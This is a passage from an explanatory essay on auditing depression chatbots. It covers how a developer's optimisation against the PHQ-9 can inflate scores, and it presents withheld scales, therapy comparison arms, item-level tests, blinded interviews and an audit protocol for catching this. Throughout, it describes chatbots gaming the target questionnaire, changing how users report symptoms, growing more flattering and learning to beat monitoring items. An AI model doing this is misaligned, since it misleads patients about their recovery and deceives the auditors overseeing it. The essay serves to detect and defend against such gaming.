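The simplest protection is a second measure of depression that an outside auditor chooses and the developer never optimises against. The auditor can hide which scale users will complete and what they score on it, but not the questions themselves, because language models' training data probably includes every well-known depression scale.

Suppose an optimised chatbot improves PHQ-9 scores by 0.50 standard deviations more than the control condition does, but scores on the withheld scale by only 0.20. With about 313 people in each arm, each estimate has a standard error of √(2/313), or 0.08. If the two estimates correlate at 0.6, the formula used for the ChatMind trial gives the gap a standard error of

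√(0.08² + 0.08² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.08 × 0.08) ≈ 0.07

The gap of 0.30 is about four times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.44, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller gap of 0.10 would be harder to detect, and a trial would need about 1,250 people per arm for an 80% chance of finding it. A small audit of a single version could therefore be as uninformative as NAEP was about a single state's gains.

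A second scale that is more similar to the first gives a more precise estimate of the gap. If the two scales correlated at 0.84, the standard error of the gap would fall to about 0.045. But similar self-report scales also share more biases, and shared biases can't be detected from the gap.

### Why the audit needs a human-delivered therapy arm

Even a large gap may not be inflation, because two good depression scales can respond differently to the same treatment. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, analysed 24 placebo-controlled trials with 5,313 patients, all using the clinician-rated 17-item Hamilton scale. The drugs' effect on six core items, including low mood and guilt, was more than three times their effect on the other 11, so a trial that used only the six would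 have made the drugs look more effective.

Nobody had optimised the drugs against those six items, which researchers had grouped together before SSRIs came to market. Side effects may be part of the explanation, since SSRIs can disturb sleep, appetite and sexual function, all of which the other items cover. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that the effect on a new, similar item could range from a strong benefit to slight harm.

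Auditors therefore need to know how scores on both scales change when patients really improve. A reference arm, in which human therapists treat patients without optimising for either score, can show this. The table gives two hypothetical results.

| Treatment | Effect on PHQ-9 | Effect on withheld scale |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised chatbot | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Human therapy, first possibility | 0.50 | 0.45 |
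| Human therapy, second possibility | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Under the first possibility, the chatbot looks as good as therapy on the PHQ-9 but achieves only 44% of therapy's effect on the withheld scale. The chatbot's gap between the two scales exceeds the therapists' by 0.25. The control group's scores cancel out of that comparison, so the standard error of the difference is again about 0.07 if the therapy arm also has 313 people. This would be good evidence that something about the chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores without an equal improvement in depression.

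In the second case, the chatbot achieves 62.5% of therapy's effect on both scales. The gap between its gains on the two scales is no reason to suspect inflation, because the withheld scale responds less to any improvement. An auditor who compared only the gaps would wrongly conclude that therapists inflate scores more than the chatbot does.

The therapy arm is expensive because it requires treating hundreds of people. It also fails as a comparison if the therapists are working towards a PHQ-9 target, as they are in England's public therapy service. If therapy changes how patients answer the questionnaire, the comparison shows only whether the chatbot does this more than therapy.

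### Unseen questions from an item bank

A fixed second scale can become a target too. An item bank is a large set of questions calibrated together so that scores from different selections are comparable, which makes it harder to exhaust. The American research programme PROMIS has a bank of 28 depression items. *Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms Post-COVID-19 Pandemic Onset in Solid Organ Transplant Recipients*, a Canadian study that used the bank, describes it as covering negative mood, views of oneself, social cognition, and loss of positive feeling and engagement. An auditor who drew eight items at random could get any of more than three million questionnaires. The bank's usual computerised version is less suitable because everybody starts with the same item.

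In *PROMIS Depression and PHQ-9*, Choi, Podrabsky and colleagues linked the two measures using data from 748 people who had completed the PHQ-9 and 20 of the PROMIS items. The totals correlated at 0.84. On the PROMIS scale, the American general population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A PHQ-9 score of 15 converts to 65.8 and a score of 10 to 59.9. If a group's average PHQ-9 score falls from 15 to 10, its PROMIS score should therefore fall by about six points, and a fall of only two would need explaining.

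Converting scores to PROMIS works for groups but not for individuals. One person's converted score typically differed from their actual PROMIS score by 6.7 points. For random groups of 75, the average difference had a standard error of only about 0.7.

The withheld scale can come from outside the bank. *Establishing a common metric for depressive symptoms* (2014) links two self-report scales, the revised Beck inventory and the CES-D, to PROMIS. *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries for 6 Frequently Used Depression Measures* lists three more linked scales. An auditor could choose any of these and calculate beforehand how far its scores should fall.

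According to *Measuring depression after spinal cord injury*, the PROMIS depression bank leaves out bodily symptoms. That makes it good at detecting reallocation. In the earlier example, a woman's PHQ-9 score fell from 14 to 9 because she slept and ate better. That fall would predict a drop of about six points on PROMIS, but her PROMIS score would probably have barely moved, because her mood and sense of worth had not changed. Checking whether she really slept better would take a sleep diary or a wearable device, since the bank does not cover sleep.

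Conversions can also fail in a new population. *Can a linking crosswalk table be applied to a different population?* reports that five of 23 PROMIS items worked differently in one cohort than in the general population. An auditor should check the conversion on the chatbot's own users before using it.

### Looking at each question separately

A second scale can reveal a discrepancy, and item scores can help to locate it. In the measurement model used earlier, a treatment that changes only depression should change each item in proportion to its loading. Halpin and Gilbert add a term for anything else the treatment does to that item:

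effect on item i = λᵢΔ + cᵢ

Here Δ is the effect on depression, λᵢ is the item's loading, and cᵢ is the extra effect on that item. Their method divides each item's effect by its loading to get the improvement in depression that the item implies. It then compares the ordinary average of these figures with a robust average that gives outlying items little or no weight.

Suppose six PHQ-9 items each imply an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations and the other three each imply 1.1. The ordinary average is 0.5, but the robust average is close to 0.2 because it gives the three outliers little weight. In Halpin and Gilbert's data, at least a tenth of the items were outliers in 13 of the 34 datasets, and 11 datasets had no outliers. Trials that reported larger effects tended to have more outlying items.

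The method takes almost no extra work if the developer has kept the item scores, but it can mislead when most items share the same distortion. If six items imply 1.1 and only three imply 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.8 and the robust average moves towards 1.1. The test still detects a discrepancy, but it makes the ordinary average look too low. Like an invariance test, it also misses a shift in all nine items that is proportional to their loadings, and it cannot distinguish an inflated item from one whose symptom the chatbot really relieves.

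Invariance tests between the arms use the same data. Randomisation makes the arms alike at the start, so if items relate to depression differently between the arms at follow-up, the treatment is probably the cause, unless different kinds of people dropped out. Halpin and Gilbert object that a scale can fail these tests while its total stays accurate, because two items can shift in opposite directions. Removing the items that shifted is also questionable, because the researchers have seen the results by then.

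More elaborate models depend on their own assumptions. In a simulation in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025), a model that assumed the same treatment effect for everyone recovered the true average when that assumption held, but its estimate was substantially biased when the effect varied between people. Chatbots probably help some users more than others, so auditors should also report simple averages.

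### Interviewers who don't know who used the chatbot

A blinded interviewer does not know which treatment a participant received, and can ask what "sleeping better" means in hours. Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 91 randomised trials that had used both self-reports and clinician ratings. Psychotherapy's effect was 0.75 standard deviations on self-reports and 0.87 on clinician ratings. When the clinicians were blinded, the effect was still 0.10 larger on their ratings than on self-reports. In trials with general adult patients, the two effects were identical.

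This is reassuring about self-reports in ordinary therapy, and it provides a rough benchmark. A chatbot with an effect of 0.50 on the PHQ-9 and 0.20 in blinded interviews would depart from the usual pattern, in which clinicians see at least as much improvement as patients report. But results varied widely between trials, so the benchmark cannot replace a therapy arm in the chatbot's own trial. The benchmark also comes from therapies, not from software that a developer had repeatedly adjusted to lower a score.

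At 45 minutes each, interviewing all 626 people in the two-arm example would take about 470 hours of staff time. Interviewing a random quarter would save most of that time but double the standard error to 0.16, too large to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably. *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression* reports that self-reports and clinicians' ratings often share only about 25% of their variance at the start of treatment, a correlation of 0.5. Some disagreement between the two is therefore normal before treatment.

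Blinding can fail when a participant mentions the chatbot, so auditors should ask interviewers to guess each person's group and check whether they guess better than chance. Interviewers also depend on what people say about themselves, so someone who has learned to describe the same exhaustion as "a bit tired" may do so with a psychiatrist too.

### Relatives and records of behaviour

A partner may notice that a user still stays in bed until noon or has stopped seeing friends. But relatives usually know about the chatbot, and they cannot directly see guilt or hopelessness. The most isolated users, for whom a chatbot might most easily replace human contact, may have nobody who can report on them.

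Behavioural records, such as days worked or hours slept, depend less on how people interpret a questionnaire. Koretz planned a similar check for schools, comparing trends in test scores with pupils' later performance in high school and college (Institute of Education Sciences, *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*, 2011).

A chatbot's effect on behaviour is hard to detect because many other things also affect behaviour. Suppose depression correlates at 0.3 with days worked, and a chatbot affects work only by reducing depression. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations on depression would then change days worked by about 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that would take nearly 4,400 people per arm. If behaviour also becomes a target, a chatbot could learn to push people back to work before they are ready.

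### Separating the chatbot from the questions

The Solomon four-group design measures how much an initial questionnaire changes the result. Researchers randomly assign people to the chatbot or the control condition, and also randomly decide who completes the PHQ-9 at the start. Everyone completes it at the end.

| Group | PHQ-9 at the start and end | PHQ-9 only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9.0 | 10.6 |
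| Control | 12.0 | 12.6 |

The chatbot appears to lower scores by 3.0 points among people who answered the questionnaire twice, but by only 2.0 among people who answered it once. Answering the first questionnaire added a point to the apparent benefit. An ordinary trial could not detect this because everyone in it answers the questionnaire at the start.

With a standard deviation of 5 points, a trial would need about 3,100 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting that extra point. That is four times as many as it would need to detect a one-point difference between two groups. Researchers also cannot use the PHQ-9 to screen participants, because half of them must not see it beforehand. If the chatbot asks the nine questions every week, researchers could instead randomise whether it asks them.

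An active comparison group controls for hope, attention and the wish to please. For a chatbot tuned on the PHQ-9, the best comparison is often the same chatbot before that tuning. Both groups then get a plausible product with the same reminders, and participants don't know which version they have. The difference between the groups' results estimates the effect of the tuning.

Such a trial needs more people because both versions may help, which would make the difference between them smaller. Halving the expected difference quadruples the required sample. The trial can also fail if tuning has made the chatbot more flattering, because its users may then like it more and want to reward it more, so the bias no longer cancels. The trial therefore still needs the withheld scale and the interviews.

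### Detecting changed standards

Anchoring vignettes can show whether people have begun to judge the same symptoms differently. A vignette might describe Anna, who wakes at four most mornings and yawns through work. Participants rate her sleep problem on the scale they use for their own. Everyone rates the same description, so if chatbot users rate Anna's problem as milder than controls do, using the chatbot has probably changed their standards.

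If chatbot users rate Anna's problem 0.3 points lower than controls do and their own problem 0.5 points lower, a simple correction leaves 0.2 points of improvement. The correction works only if people judge Anna as they judge themselves. Therapy might make people kinder to themselves without changing how they judge others, and the vignette would not detect that. Vignettes add only a few minutes to a survey, but people may remember their earlier ratings, and a changed standard can be part of recovery.

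Retesting people after they stop using the chatbot can show whether its effect on their answers depends on continued use. An auditor could end access for everyone and repeat the PHQ-9 and the withheld scale three months later. If the PHQ-9 advantage disappears while the smaller advantage on the withheld scale remains, that suggests continued use had been inflating the PHQ-9 advantage. If both disappear, people may have relapsed. Some changes in how people answer could also last for months.

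This design takes support away from people who may still need it, so the auditor has to arrange other care. People may also switch to another chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently, and that long, scheduled studies lose participants. If disappointed users are the ones who leave, the follow-up results will look better than they should.

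### Choosing the best of twenty versions

In the earlier example of a developer testing ten equally good versions, the winner's whole lead was luck. When versions really differ, part of the lead is real. Suppose 20 versions have true effects on PHQ-9 scores that vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Trial error again has a standard deviation of 0.5. The observed results then have a standard deviation of

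√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 20 versions looks about 1.3 points better than the average version. Half of the variance between results is error, so its expected true advantage is half as large, about 0.66 points.

Without retesting on new users, the developer could correct for this by halving the winner's lead, but it would need good estimates of both variances.

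A second trial removes the luck from the winning version's lead but does not restore measurement invariance. If changes in how users answer account for half of the variance in the versions' true effects on scores, the second trial will still find a lead of about 0.66 points, but only about 0.33 points of it will reflect less depression. Choosing versions by the withheld scale instead would make that scale an optimisation target too.

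### A protocol

These designs can work together if the developer and the auditor give each measure one job before training starts.

| Job | Measure | Who sees the results | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | PHQ-9, with clinicians' ratings of replies | Developer | Training, tuning and choosing versions |
| Monitoring | Randomly drawn PROMIS items and a sleep diary | Developer, on dates fixed in advance | Pausing training or returning to an earlier version |
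| Final verdict | Withheld scale and blinded interviews | Auditor, until the trial ends | Deciding what the developer may claim |

The developer first writes down what it wants to claim, for example that the chatbot reduces depression in adults with moderate symptoms. The auditor then chooses the final measures, registers the analysis, and doesn't tell the developer which measures it chose. During training, the developer compares PHQ-9 gains with PROMIS gains. A growing gap between them is a reason to stop and read conversations, even before anyone knows the cause.

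When training ends, the developer freezes one version. The auditor recruits new people and randomly assigns them to that version, the untuned version, human therapy or usual care. With 313 people in each of the four arms, the trial needs 1,252 participants. Everyone completes the PHQ-9, the withheld scale and a few vignettes, and has a blinded interview. The auditor repeats the scales after access ends. If the budget is too small for all of this, the auditor should prioritize the untuned version, the withheld scale and the interviews. Without the human therapy arm, the auditor should report a gap but not call it inflation.

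The developer should base the claim on the final measures and report the PHQ-9 result alongside them. In the audit example, the effect of 0.20 on the withheld scale has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36. If therapy had moved both scales about equally, the developer could claim a small benefit of 0.20 but not one of 0.50.

An audit measure can no longer be used to audit a product once its results have influenced that product, because it has become an optimisation target. This can happen by accident if users tell the chatbot about the questions and those conversations become training data, so the auditor should keep all conversations from the trial out of training. Another company could still use the measure for a chatbot that the results have never influenced.

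The monitoring measures lose validity first, because the developer sees the results often and each decision to return to an earlier version selects somewhat for better scores on them. New random items slow this, but they all come from one bank, and a chatbot could learn to raise or lower answers to that whole kind of question. The developer should therefore log each decision that used a monitoring result, and the auditor should replace the measure after a number of such decisions agreed in advance.

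Repeated attempts at the final trial are also a form of selection. If a useless chatbot has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits ten useless versions has a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The auditor should count every attempt and make the passing standard stricter each time. Once the developer has seen a failed version's scores, the withheld scale can be used only for monitoring, and the next version needs a final measure whose results the developer has never seen.
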